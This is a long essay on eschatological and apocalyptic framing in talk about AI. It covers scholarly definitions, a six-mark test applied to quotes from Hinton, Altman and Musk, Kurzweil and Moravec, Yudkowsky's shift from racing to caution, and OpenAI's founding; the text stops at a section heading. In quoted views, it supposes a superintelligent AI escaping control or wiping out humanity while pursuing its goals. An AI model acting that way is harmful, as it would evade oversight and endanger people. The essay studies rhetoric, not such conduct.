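# Apocalyptic and salvific language in AI: how labs, researchers and investors use it, and with what effects

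## What eschatological framing is and how it is studied

Eschatology, from the Greek *eschaton*, is the part of religious teaching that deals with how history ends, who faces judgment, who escapes it, and what comes afterwards. Scholars of religion also use the term more loosely. TIME's *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (2026) applies it to any set of beliefs about where things are heading and what that implies for the present. Its examples include the politics of Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist, and of Stephen Miller, an architect of the US immigration crackdown.

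Eschatological framing is the practice of presenting AI as a near and final turning point that will bring ruin or salvation to everyone. People who build, fund and study AI often talk about it this way. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Many of those involved expect superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people, to follow. Some promise an end to disease and poverty, others warn of human extinction, and occasionally the same person does both. Whether AI will in fact ruin or save anyone is a separate question from how people present it, and only evidence about AI can settle it.

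### From ancient apocalypses to a test for modern texts

"Apocalypse" comes from *apokalypsis*, the Greek word for revelation and the first word of the New Testament's Book of Revelation. In a 1979 journal issue edited by John Collins, a group of biblical scholars defined the apocalypse as a type of writing. Their definition, which Felix Just reproduces, describes a story in which an otherworldly being gives a human a revelation that looks ahead to a final salvation and discloses a supernatural world. Later scholars proposed adding that an apocalypse is meant to interpret present circumstances in light of that future and to use divine authority to change how its audience behaves.

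*Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) reads AI leaders as heirs of the biblical prophets. It attributes to Collins a long passage that is a looser paraphrase from the *Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements* (CDAMM). The error matters a little because in the paraphrase such writing "can" look to a final salvation, whereas in the 1979 definition salvation is part of what makes a text an apocalypse.

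Apocalypticism, a worldview, is a more useful concept here than the apocalypse in the strict sense, which involves a revelation from a being such as an angel, a source no technology executive cites. Collins defines apocalypticism as "the ideology of a movement that shares the conceptual structure of the apocalypses". Lorenzo DiTommaso, whom Lagerkvist and colleagues also quote, breaks that structure into axioms. In his account, a transcendent reality defines everything that exists and is almost wholly hidden from us, and two irreducible forces, usually good and evil, contend in the present world. CDAMM uses a broader definition that includes secular expectations that the world, or the existing social order, will soon end or change beyond recognition.

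In everyday English, "apocalypse" now usually means catastrophe. *AI apocalypse?* (Fauria, 2025), an Associated Press report on religious language in Silicon Valley, quotes Domenico Agostini, who studies ancient apocalyptic literature in Naples: "In the ancient world, apocalyptic is not negative." According to the report, apocalypses encouraged Jews and Christians in times of hardship or persecution. Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, describes the hope they offered: "God is promising a new world." Promises of an AI paradise are therefore closer to the ancient meaning than warnings of extinction are.

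A millenarian movement organises around a total, imminent and collective transformation of this world. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021) sets out the scholar Catherine Wessinger's types of millennialism. Catastrophic millennialists believe the present order has to perish before a better one can replace it. Progressive millennialists believe people will build the better world themselves through steady work. Avertive millennialists believe the right human response can still prevent disaster. Campaigns to halt AI look avertive, and promises of AI-driven cures look progressive. A person who expects extinction with nothing after it fits none of these types, because they don't expect anyone to be saved.

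Millenarian beliefs can motivate armed revolt. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, which mixed Buddhist and Christian millenarian themes, almost brought down China's Qing dynasty. CenSAMM also observe that liberals have used millenarian vocabulary to dismiss opponents on the left and the right as fanatics, so anyone who uses the label is likely to meet suspicion.

From these definitions a reader can draw six marks to look for in a text about AI.

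1. **A final turning point.** History divides into a before and an after, with no way back.
2. **Nearness.** The turn comes within the audience's lifetime, and often within a few years.
3. **A total stake.** Ruin or rescue falls on everyone.
4. **Two opposed camps.** The speaker sorts people, firms or nations into a right side and a wrong one.
5. **A chosen agent.** Someone has special insight or a special duty, as the seer and the messiah do in the older texts.
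6. **A promised world afterwards.** The speaker describes the life that waits on the far side.

A text counts as eschatological framing when it describes a final turning point, presents it as near and treats everything as at stake. The framing is fuller when the text also divides people into camps, identifies an agent and promises a new world. Each of these features can be present to a greater or lesser degree. Collins himself, in *The Genre Apocalypse Reconsidered*, conceded that "genres have fuzzy edges" and that some works fit the 1979 definition but are quite untypical. He preferred to start from a few clear exemplars and ask how closely other works resemble them.

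Five examples show how the test works. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of today's AI, told Fauria of the technology: "It really is godlike." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described his company's one real product as "magic intelligence in the sky"; The Decoder's *OpenAI's big goal is magic intelligence in the sky* gives the context. In a TED interview, Altman spoke of a "once-in-human-history transition" in which people stop being the smartest thing on the planet. The entrepreneur Elon Musk said on television in 2023 that there was a non-trivial probability of AI leading to "civilization destruction", which comes close to a plain risk estimate. The last example is a summary by the journalist Sigal Samuel, which Christianity Today reprints: life as we know it may soon be over, so we need to bet everything on something that can save us.

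| | Turning point | Near | Total stake | Camps | Agent | World after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, "godlike" | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Altman, "magic intelligence" | no | no | no | no | partly | no |
| Altman, "transition" | yes | yes | partly | no | no | no |
| Musk, "non-trivial" | partly | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Samuel's summary | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | partly |

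Hinton's remark is the most openly religious of the five, but it scores zero because it compares AI to a god without making any claim about history. Altman's "transition" contains no religious word and nearly passes. It falls short only because humans no longer being the most intelligent is neither ruin nor rescue, at least not yet. A search for words like "god" and "magic" would have wrongly ranked Hinton's remark above Altman's.

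Musk's estimate fails, as it should. It has a large stake, no date, and a probability where a prophet would have a certainty.

The one example that clearly passes the test is more awkward, because Samuel is summarising what she takes other people to believe, and summarising removes the hedges. Critics' summaries will tend to score higher than the texts they summarise, which is a reason to run the test on the original wording. It is also better to test the full text, because a single sentence seldom has room to describe both camps and a promised world.

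The test cannot handle every case alone. Suppose a researcher writes flatly, "I think there is a 90 percent chance that AI kills everyone within five years." The sentence passes the test because it includes a turning point, nearness and a total stake, but this is not a fault, since all three are part of what the researcher believes. Framing in such a text would show in what surrounds the number, such as whether the writer also divides the world into camps or presents someone as the rescuer, because stating a probability requires neither.

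### An actual church

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who made a fortune in self-driving cars, went beyond framing AI in religious terms when he filed papers in 2015 for a religious non-profit named Way of the Future. According to the University of Chicago Divinity School, its aim in the filing was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Business Insider's *Ex-Google executive Anthony Levandowski is founding a church* lists plans for a gospel called "The Manual", public ceremonies and probably a building. Levandowski told *Wired* in 2017 that what engineers were going to create "will effectively be a god", arguing that nobody has a better word for something a billion times smarter than the smartest human.

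The church stayed small. Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) reports, from state and federal records, that it dissolved at the end of 2020. Epstein's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* dates the closing to February 2021 and adds that the church gave its remaining money, about $172,000, to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. In November 2023 Levandowski announced a revival and said that a "couple thousand people" were joining.

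Levandowski's church practiced open worship, with a deity, rites and tax paperwork, but its eschatology had little urgency. He expected the god to arrive "not next week or next year", and these accounts of the church contain little about enemies or a last chance. Altman's "transition" involves an imminent break in human history but no worship. The number of people who literally worship AI, which appears to be tiny, is therefore a poor guide to how common eschatological framing is, and an executive who sincerely denies having any religion may still be using it.

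### Discourse, expectations and frames

Researchers have three main tools for working out what such language does.

The European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR) describes critical discourse analysis as research on texts "in their contexts of use, production and reception". Analysts look closely at wording, including verbs, pronouns and missing actors. The sentence "AGI is coming", for example, presents AGI as arriving on its own and leaves out the people building it. In "We have to get there first", the speaker decides who belongs to the "we" and takes the race itself as given. Wording like this can make the decisions of a few companies look like natural events, and it tends to make the speaker the person to consult about them.

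The standard complaint about critical discourse analysis is that analysts are biased. Stubbs (1997), in *Whorf's children*, argues that the method is partly circular and repeats the old, unanswered criticism that "analysts find what they expect to find". Breeze, in *Critical discourse analysis and its critics*, reviews about twenty years of objections, including the field's mostly negative focus and the unresolved question of how actual readers respond to the texts.

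*Prophetic memory* shows how easily this happens. Lagerkvist and colleagues gathered material partly by searching for AI together with apocalypse, doomsday scenarios and end times, which made apocalyptic results almost certain. They say they did not aim for a comprehensive survey. When the historian Yuval Noah Harari denies being a prophet, they treat the denial as another resemblance, because the biblical prophet Amos denied it too. If accepting and refusing the title both confirm the reading, nothing Harari said about being a prophet could count against it. Researchers can avoid this problem reasonably well by setting their criteria before reading, applying them to allies and opponents alike, and including some texts that should not meet them.

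The sociology of expectations studies what a promise does before anyone knows whether it is true, including how it can help to fulfil itself. For example, a founder announces that AGI is a few years off. Investors fund the company because even a modest chance of that would be worth a great deal. The money buys chips and attracts researchers, some of whom come because of the announcement. Rivals cannot tell whether the founder is right, so they make similar investments, and officials start to accommodate the industry. Some progress follows that would not have happened otherwise. Many such promises draw on what Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim call a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared and publicly performed vision of the good future that a technology is supposed to bring.

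Altman's "magic intelligence in the sky" makes more sense with this tool than with the six marks. Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI earlier that year, and The Decoder reports that Altman was hoping for more, from Microsoft and others, to cover the cost of advanced models. Altman said ChatGPT and the company's other offerings were only "channels into our one single product". Calling that product "magic intelligence" barely describes the software, but it suggests to funders that current sales are a poor measure of what the company is worth. This approach is weak at establishing causation, since investors may have been responding to ChatGPT's popularity and might have invested anyway.

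Frame analysis goes back to the sociologist Erving Goffman, who elaborated it in 1974 (Benford, 1997). Media scholars took it up soon afterwards, and a 1986 article by David Snow, Robert Benford and two colleagues spurred its use in research on social movements. Polletta and Chen (2011) quote Snow and Benford's definition of frames as sets of beliefs that give meaning to events in ways "intended to mobilize potential adherents", to win bystanders' support and to demobilise opponents. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) divides a frame into a diagnosis (what is wrong and who is to blame), a prognosis (what to do about it) and a motivation (why people should join in). Hinton's campaign fits this scheme. The diagnosis is uncontrolled and unregulated AI, the prognosis is political action, and the motivation is alarm. "We're trying to wake people up", Hinton told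 Fauria, so that the public puts pressure on politicians.

Vague frames seem to do worse. Daniel Cress and David Snow studied fifteen organisations working on behalf of homeless people and found that clear, coherent diagnoses and remedies mattered most for whether a group reached its goals. Asking named service providers to fix shelter conditions was much better than blaming "the government" for "homelessness", which was too vague. If that carries over to AI, and it may not, "stop the apocalypse" should accomplish less than a specific demand about a particular kind of system. Evidence was thin for a long time. In 1997, more than a decade after his article with Snow, Benford was still calling for systematic empirical studies of how movements frame issues.

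### Keeping the claim apart from its framing

A resemblance between AI warnings and old prophecies that failed is not enough to show that the warnings are probably wrong. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, comes close to arguing that it is. The paper describes a six-stage millenarian pattern (a soiled world, prophecy, tribulation, mortal danger, intervention and utopia) and finds every stage in talk about AI. Thelot concludes that policymakers need not worry as much about the warnings, and is more interested in them as a sign of ancient anxieties.

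The conclusion does not follow, because whether a machine will escape control depends on how it works and who is watching it, not on whether the claim resembles scripture. Thelot also partly constructs the match by combining different people's views. The prophecy of escape from mortal bodies comes from AI's enthusiasts, while the warning of mortal danger comes mostly from its critics, so few people may believe the complete six-stage story.

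Thelot's better argument is a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world. This record is a fair reason to ask anyone making a new prediction for evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. Most of the entries are religious claims, which offered no mechanism that anyone could inspect. And every prediction of a literal end on such a list must have failed, because nobody would have survived a correct one to record it.

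Insiders make a milder version of the charge. According to Christianity Today, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that much of the "breathless enthusiasm for AGI" is misplaced religious impulse. Clark is criticizing the enthusiasm, so one can agree with him and still think that AGI is likely.

The wording of a claim needs scrutiny even when the claim is true. Even if AGI is close, a chief executive who says so during a funding round gains from saying it, and gains more if the wording makes one company look indispensable. Geraci, who coined the label "Apocalyptic AI" for an earlier generation of such predictions, points out to Fauria that "there's a financial incentive to Sam Altman saying AGI is right around the corner", which was not really the case twenty years ago. An incentive is a reason to check the claim against other sources, but it does not show that the claim is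 false. Critics have incentives too. On a podcast that promoted Meta's own AI, Mark Zuckerberg mocked rivals for talking as if they were "creating God or something".

People also confuse forecasts with preferences. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* distinguishes descriptive eschatology, a belief about what will happen, from normative eschatology, a belief about what should happen. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly holds that digital life is both the natural and the desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Someone else could expect digital minds to displace us and be appalled. A text that treats "it will happen" and "it should happen" as the same claim is framing the future, even if its forecast proves correct.

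### What evidence of an effect would look like

According to TIME, "What you believe is coming determines what you feel obligated to do today". This claim about belief is plausible. It is harder to establish whether the wording has any effect beyond that of the belief, and the answer could differ for people's risk estimates, the race between developers and policy.

The best evidence on whether apocalyptic language changes risk estimates would come from an experiment. Researchers would give readers the same forecast, with the same number, randomly assigning half to read it in plain prose and half in apocalyptic prose. They would then ask everyone for the probability of a defined outcome by a defined date. The outcome needs a definition because "p(doom)", the field's slang for such a probability, refers to extinction for some people and a permanent loss of human control for others. A correlation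 between dark language and high estimates would be weak evidence that the language raises the estimates, since people who are already frightened choose frightening words.

Racing here means pressure on rival labs or states to move faster and spend less on safety. Evidence for it would have to come from companies' decisions to bring forward a launch or cut short safety testing, since opinion data is of limited use. It would also have to include minutes, emails or testimony in which the people responsible gave the approaching turning point as their reason. A comparison is needed too, because companies also rush products out in markets where apocalyptic language plays no part. Lagerkvist and colleagues write that apocalyptic stories "seem to attract more rather than less investment", and point to executives who warn of extinction while investing heavily in AI. Their examples show that the warnings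 and the investment coexist, but not that either caused the other.

A survey experiment can show that an eschatological framing raises public support for a policy, such as a pause in AI development. Showing that the framing changed a law is much harder. A researcher has to trace the argument from a speech to a hearing to the text of a bill, and give grounds for thinking that legislators would have acted differently without it. The researcher also has to establish which policy the framing favored, because the same framing can support opposite ones. If AI is presented as a final turning point, one politician may conclude that the country must halt development because no mistake can be undone, while another may conclude that it must hurry because a rival cannot be allowed to get there first.

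## Moravec, Kurzweil and the early Singularity movement

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, first wrote about copying human minds into computers in 1978, in the magazine *Analog*. He followed this with two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought much the same ideas to a far larger audience in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

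The Singularity in Kurzweil's title is a supposed point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that ordinary forecasting fails. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had popularized the word. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added: "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." The thirty years passed in 2023 and the human era had not ended, so his prediction was at least early. His abstract counts as eschatological framing because it describes a final turning point, gives a near date and puts everything at stake. It has no chosen agent, and it also lacks the promised world that Moravec and Kurzweil supplied.

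### What they promised

Moravec and Kurzweil base their argument on computer hardware. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. Kurzweil treats it as one case of a "Law of Accelerating Returns", under which orderly systems, including human culture, grow exponentially. If that is right, machines will overtake people within decades (Kurzweil's date for the Singularity was 2045). By then, they argue, brain science will have advanced enough to copy the pattern of a mind into a machine, where it can live forever.

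Both hold that a person is that pattern and not the body that carries it, so the copy is as good as the original. Kurzweil's view that copying offers eternal life depends on this premise. Anyone who thinks the copy would be a different person with your memories will conclude that it commemorates you very well but that you have not survived.

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) reports that these writers also expect uploaded minds, given enough computing power, to bring back the dead by simulating them in fine detail. The minds will then spread through space and turn the cosmos into one enormous thinking computer. The writers present this future as both inevitable and morally good.

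### Checking Geraci's parallels

Geraci argues that these books repeat the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as 4 Ezra and Revelation. In the ancient texts, God is about to defeat the evil that makes good people suffer and set up a purified kingdom. Because sin taints human beings, they will receive glorified bodies to live in it. Moravec and Kurzweil replace God with evolution.

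One parallel is dualism, a split between a valuable mind and a body that holds it back. Kurzweil ranks mind above body when he writes that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine". But the ancient dualism is a war between good and evil, and Kurzweil's sentence describes no such conflict, since a body that forgets things and wears out is a nuisance rather than an evil force.

Alienation, a feature of the ancient apocalypses, fits Moravec and Kurzweil less well. Geraci cites Moravec's complaint that the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" is the worst aspect of death. But most people regret death, whereas the ancient apocalypses comforted believers under hardship or persecution. The prologue to Kurzweil (2005), *The Singularity Is Near*, has nearly the opposite mood. His parents had fled the Holocaust, so he could have written about persecution, but he draws instead on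 a series of childhood adventure books whose young hero always thinks his way out of trouble, and on a family religion of "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas".

Geraci is most convincing on the new world. Kurzweil divides history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of human and machine intelligence, and "The Universe Wakes Up", when, in a line Geraci quotes, "dumb" matter turns into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". Apocalyptic writers since the Book of Daniel have also divided history into ages that lead up to a last one. Moravec describes two stages, as Revelation does with its thousand-year reign before the new heaven and earth. Machines first give people a "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci compares to Eden, and uploading comes afterwards.

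The idea of a purified body fits Moravec and Kurzweil only partly. Both expect minds to live first in robots and later in no physical body at all, and their promise to resurrect the dead is about as close to the religious hope as a secular writer could get. But Kurzweil also writes about redesigning the digestive system, programmable blood and "Human Body Version 3.0", which are closer to medical engineering than to resurrection. Geraci concedes that others in the group differ. Kevin Warwick expects people to become cyborgs and keep their flesh, and David Levy does not commit himself.

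Geraci also says that the outcome is preordained in both literatures. That is too strong for Kurzweil, whose book has a chapter on dangers with the headings "A Panoply of Existential Risks" and "A Program for GNR Defense" (genetics, nanotechnology and robotics). If he thought evolution guaranteed the outcome, he would not need to propose a defence programme. He is closer to Wessinger's progressive millennialists, who count on human effort.

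So the authors' promises do resemble those of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers, but their reasons for wanting these things are only weakly similar. Geraci goes further and writes that belief in uploading and transcendent machines is "the result of" Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs. His best evidence is a comparison with Japan, where priests performed Shinto rites for new factory robots and the engineer Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Robots there had a place in religious life that didn't depend on a need to escape the body. This suggests that local religion shapes how people talk about machines, but Japan and the United States differ in much besides religion. The wish not to die is also older than the Book of Revelation and could lead people to believe in uploading without any apocalyptic influence.

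Kurzweil gained from the story. Geraci lists a *Rolling Stone* profile, the founding of Singularity University, and a biographical film that was one of 24 the Tribeca festival accepted from more than 2,200 entries. Kurzweil was open about the commercial side, placing the heading "Get Eighty Trillion Dollars—Limited Time Only" under "The Singularity as Economic Imperative". Geraci also makes the larger claim that such books help steer corporate and government decisions about robotics, but supporting it would require tracing particular decisions back to the books.

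Publishing can also make the wording stronger. In his last draft of a magazine article on the economics of the Singularity, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that our grandchildren's economy "may" follow a break "just as dramatic" as the farming and industrial revolutions. In the printed version, he expected a break "more dramatic" than either, as he pointed out on his blog.

### Two objections from opposite directions

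Many transhumanists, people who want technology to lift the limits on human lifespan and ability, reject the religious label. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young American writer who wanted to build a superhuman AI, rejected it early and bluntly in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000). He defined the Singularity as a "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event" and told anyone who identified it with Armageddon to keep quiet about it. He distinguished technology from magic by whether you do something by pressing a button or by chanting a spell.

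Yudkowsky's denial does not rebut Geraci, because Yudkowsky's test concerns how the event comes about and Geraci is writing about the shape of the story. The story can still be apocalyptic if someone brings about the last day by pressing a button. Yudkowsky himself used the words "Apotheosis", "Transcendence" and "godhood", and Geraci notes that Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion. The denial still matters because someone who believes a button will bring about the event accepts that it might not work, and will look at evidence that it doesn't.

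The computing scholar Syed Mustafa Ali thinks Geraci is right about religion but leaves out race. Ali (2019), in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, points out that Geraci writes of "our traditionally religious concerns" as if they were everyone's, when the people concerned are overwhelmingly white, male and Western. Geraci's account of uploading does not mention the race of the body left behind. Ali adds that the twelfth-century monk Joachim of Fiore, an important figure in millenarian thought, identified the Muslim ruler Saladin as an Antichrist, and that Columbus held views derived from Joachim's. Ali concludes that Apocalyptic AI and talk of existential risk may be a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for "maintaining white hegemony under nonwhite contestation".

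The omission is real, and Yudkowsky's early writing gives Ali some support. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) wanted "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley" as allies, and listed "disadvantaged youth" and the "urban poor" among the groups whose reactions the movement would have to worry about. But his definition of a Singularitarian also required that the Singularity be for all of humanity. Ali could fairly reply that he is objecting to exactly this, a small group speaking for everyone. Ali's stronger thesis, that the talk works to protect white dominance, needs evidence that it has had that effect or that someone meant it to, and a shared ancestry with crusading Christianity isn't evidence of either.

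### From full speed to "I had to stop"

Yudkowsky's early writing allows a test that Moravec's and Kurzweil's books do not, because he kept much of the story and reversed the advice.

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) describes finding a book by Vinge in a library and reading that history would reach a point beyond human understanding. He thought that Vinge was right, and then thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." He soon wrote his own essay and announced it to a mailing list. In that message, *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) offered readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

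By 2000 he had an argument for hurrying. He expected nanotechnology, machines built at the scale of molecules, to lead to a very short war across the whole planet. In the *Principles* he reasoned that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that superintelligence should come first because only it could have a conscience. He argued that delay would not remove the choice, that 150,000 people were dying every day in the meantime, and that a ban would hand the technology to rogue states and terrorists. He even said that if superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, "dying in the creation of something better" would still be less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnology war.

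The *Plan* set a target of 2010, preferably 2005, as a deadline for beating nanotechnology rather than a forecast. It openly discussed what to tell different audiences. Internet tycoons and programmers would get the full message, while introductory pages might tone it down. It expected most of the money to come from a few large donors, hopefully Silicon Valley millionaires. If governments tried to regulate AI, the *Plan* said, the movement should oppose or evade the rules and, if necessary, move the project to Australia or China. In this case, the framing accompanied a definite policy of keeping the state out.

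Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (the institute's later name), its mission on its tax forms was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" meant designed to be good to people. In his 2001 revision of the *Principles*, Yudkowsky admitted that this idea had complicated matters. He had once been sure that a superintelligence would be super-ethical, but now he thought somebody had to make it so.

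Eliezer Yudkowsky dates his reversal to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes looking back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and seeing what they would have done if they had worked. He had treated the future as indestructible, but now realised that "Nature was allowed to kill me" and that he "had to stop". He had also once argued that if careful people slow down for safety, careless rivals will win. He now thought that people who argued this could vividly imagine losing the race, but that the possibility of making a fatal mistake themselves didn't seem real to them.

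This is a memoir, written six years afterwards to teach a lesson, and the institute's wording changed more slowly than he says his mind did. A blog post from April 2004, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), quotes the institute describing itself as a charity "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". The mission on its tax forms did not change until 2007. Later texts state a different aim. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write that the institute wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines smart enough to improve themselves become far more intelligent than people. In 2011 the Singularity Institute described its purpose in more ordinary terms, as making the effects of advanced machine intelligence "beneficial for society".

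The six marks from the opening section make the comparison easier.

| Mark | Yudkowsky in 2000 | Yudkowsky in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Turning point | The first minds smarter than ours | The same |
| Nearness | Target 2010, preferably 2005 | No date |
| Total stake | Endless life for everyone, or a sterilised Earth | "Six billion thuds" |
| Camps | Singularitarians and "Luddites" | Those who see the danger and AI builders who don't |
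| Agent | A small group that builds the AI | Someone who first works out how to make it safe |
| World after | "Apotheosis" | Not described |

Yudkowsky still believed in a turning point at which everything was at stake, and that a few people with unusual insight had a special duty. But he now saw the danger in AI itself rather than in nanotechnology, and he saw hurrying as the threat rather than the remedy. He drew opposite conclusions from much the same story, so the story alone cannot have determined them. By his account, he had changed his belief about how a particular kind of machine would behave. He has since gone further and campaigned to stop the development of superintelligence altogether.

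### The argument from failed predictions

Journalists and critics had long compared such beliefs to religion in passing. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* opens with the interviewer's astonishment at smart people who believe preposterous things, and mentions Yudkowsky alongside a geneticist who believes in the resurrection of Jesus. In early 2010, a user called taw put the comparison in statistical terms on LessWrong, the forum on reasoning that Yudkowsky had founded.

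The argument uses reference-class forecasting, also called the outside view. To predict how something will go, you set its details aside and look at how similar things went. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes an experiment in which students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, which was when they said they had usually finished such work. Their predictions would have been much more accurate if they had considered only when they finished last time. Taw put the Singularity in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", gave that class a success rate of zero, and concluded that the Singularity would not come either.

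Even on the argument's own terms, a probability of zero is too low, because a string of failures makes success look unlikely but not impossible. Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate. It starts by treating every success rate *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and averaging *p* with those chances as weights gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next attempt succeeds. Thelot's list has more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world, and for 200 failures the probability is 1/202, or about 0.5 percent.

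Half a percent is low, but if the predicted event is the death of all eight billion people, it still amounts to an expected 40 million deaths. A sceptic who offers this figure as a reason to stop worrying needs to justify that conclusion.

The figure is also less reliable than it looks. Laplace's rule treats the 200 predictions as independent draws with the same success rate, but groups often set a new date after one passes. If the list represented twenty independent movements, the rule would give 1/22, or about 4.5 percent.

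The choice of reference class makes an even bigger difference. On taw's class, nothing happens. Hanson (2008), in *Outside View of Singularity*, also took an outside view, but his class was the moments when growth jumped to a faster rate, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From the spacing of these jumps, he judged that another was perhaps overdue, after which the economy might double every week to month. He also argued that early adopters had gained less of an advantage with each jump, so he did not expect a single AI in a basement to take over the world.

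Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis". He wrote that he could just as easily put self-improving AI in a class with the origin of life and the start of human design, and conclude that cautious forecasters would end up looking foolish. In his view, the outside view works for student essays because each new essay is much like earlier ones, so past results are a good guide. He did not think prophecies like those in the Book of Daniel were similar enough to AI to provide such a guide. For AI, he preferred to reason about causes and accept vague predictions.

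Hanson answered in the comments that he had never tried to close the discussion and had spent much time on Yudkowsky's detailed arguments. He objected to their main concepts, "intelligence" and "self-improving", and wanted to know what details these concepts left out and how well others had done when reasoning with them. Yudkowsky granted that Hanson did not usually try to halt debate, but maintained that he had done so in the 2008 post.

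Laplace's rule also does not account for the fact that nobody survives a correct prediction of extinction to record it. The list would show only failures whether such predictions came true a tenth of the time or one time in a million, so the rate cannot be inferred from the failures alone. Philosophers dispute how much this weakens the evidence, because a high rate would also have made it unlikely that anyone was here to compile the list. Promises of paradise do not have this problem, because people would have noticed if one had come true. The list of failures therefore counts in full against Kurzweil's promise of immortality, but less heavily against a warning of extinction.

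The record is still useful as a starting point. A stranger who makes such a claim should get odds of 1 to 201 before anyone has heard the reasons. To reach even odds, the stranger needs evidence that is about 200 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. An argument about mechanism can in principle provide that. People had failed to build a flying machine for centuries before 1903, but counting those failures would have been a poor way to judge the Wright brothers' chances, because they had a tested wing.

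Yudkowsky's own history makes it hard to dismiss Hanson's question about how such reasoning has fared before. In 2000 he had a mechanism too, with reasons why nanotechnology would bring war, why a ban would fail and why AI had to come first. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he describes these as "careful arguments" and says that the course they supported would have killed him.

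## OpenAI's founding and the argument for building it first

The build-it-first argument is that dangerous AI is coming anyway, so careful people should build it before careless ones do. Yudkowsky gave up this argument in 2002, but it has since become the founding rationale of several AI companies. OpenAI is the best case for studying how the argument developed, because a lawsuit made many of its founders' private messages public.

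### From the demon to a "Manhattan Project"

At an MIT symposium in October 2014, an audience member asked Elon Musk whether he planned to enter the field of AI, according to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*. He answered with a warning. CSER, a Cambridge research centre, quotes him in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* as calling AI probably "our biggest existential threat", asking for "some regulatory oversight" and saying that "we're summoning the demon". Musk says it "doesn't work out" for the man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon.

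Musk's remark uses a religious image but has only one of the six marks, a total stake. The fool in his story thinks he can control what he summons. That also fairly describes anyone who starts an AI lab because AI is dangerous, as Musk did when he co-founded one fourteen months after the remark.

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Sam Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He did not think the machine had to be malicious. Almost any goal could make use of resources that people need, so a machine might wipe us out much as we wash bacteria off our hands. In his second post, reproduced in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, he argued for regulation. He wanted governments to monitor companies' progress, require safeguards such as computers cut off from any network, and fund safety research. He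 thought the danger was "probably still decades away" and did not say who should build the machine, though he hoped regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages from court filings and OpenAI's own posts.

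Altman's view of the danger had not changed between the posts and the email. His argument for moving from regulating AI to building it rests on his judgment that nobody could stop its development, which he stated in one sentence without argument. He promised that the lab would support all regulation, but in June he proposed holding back a planned letter on regulation until the lab was under way. That month, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reported his remark that AI would probably end the world, but that people would build some "great companies" first. The remark sounds like a joke, though he also said that if he were Barack Obama, he would commit maybe $100 billion to AI safety research.

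### What the founders were afraid of

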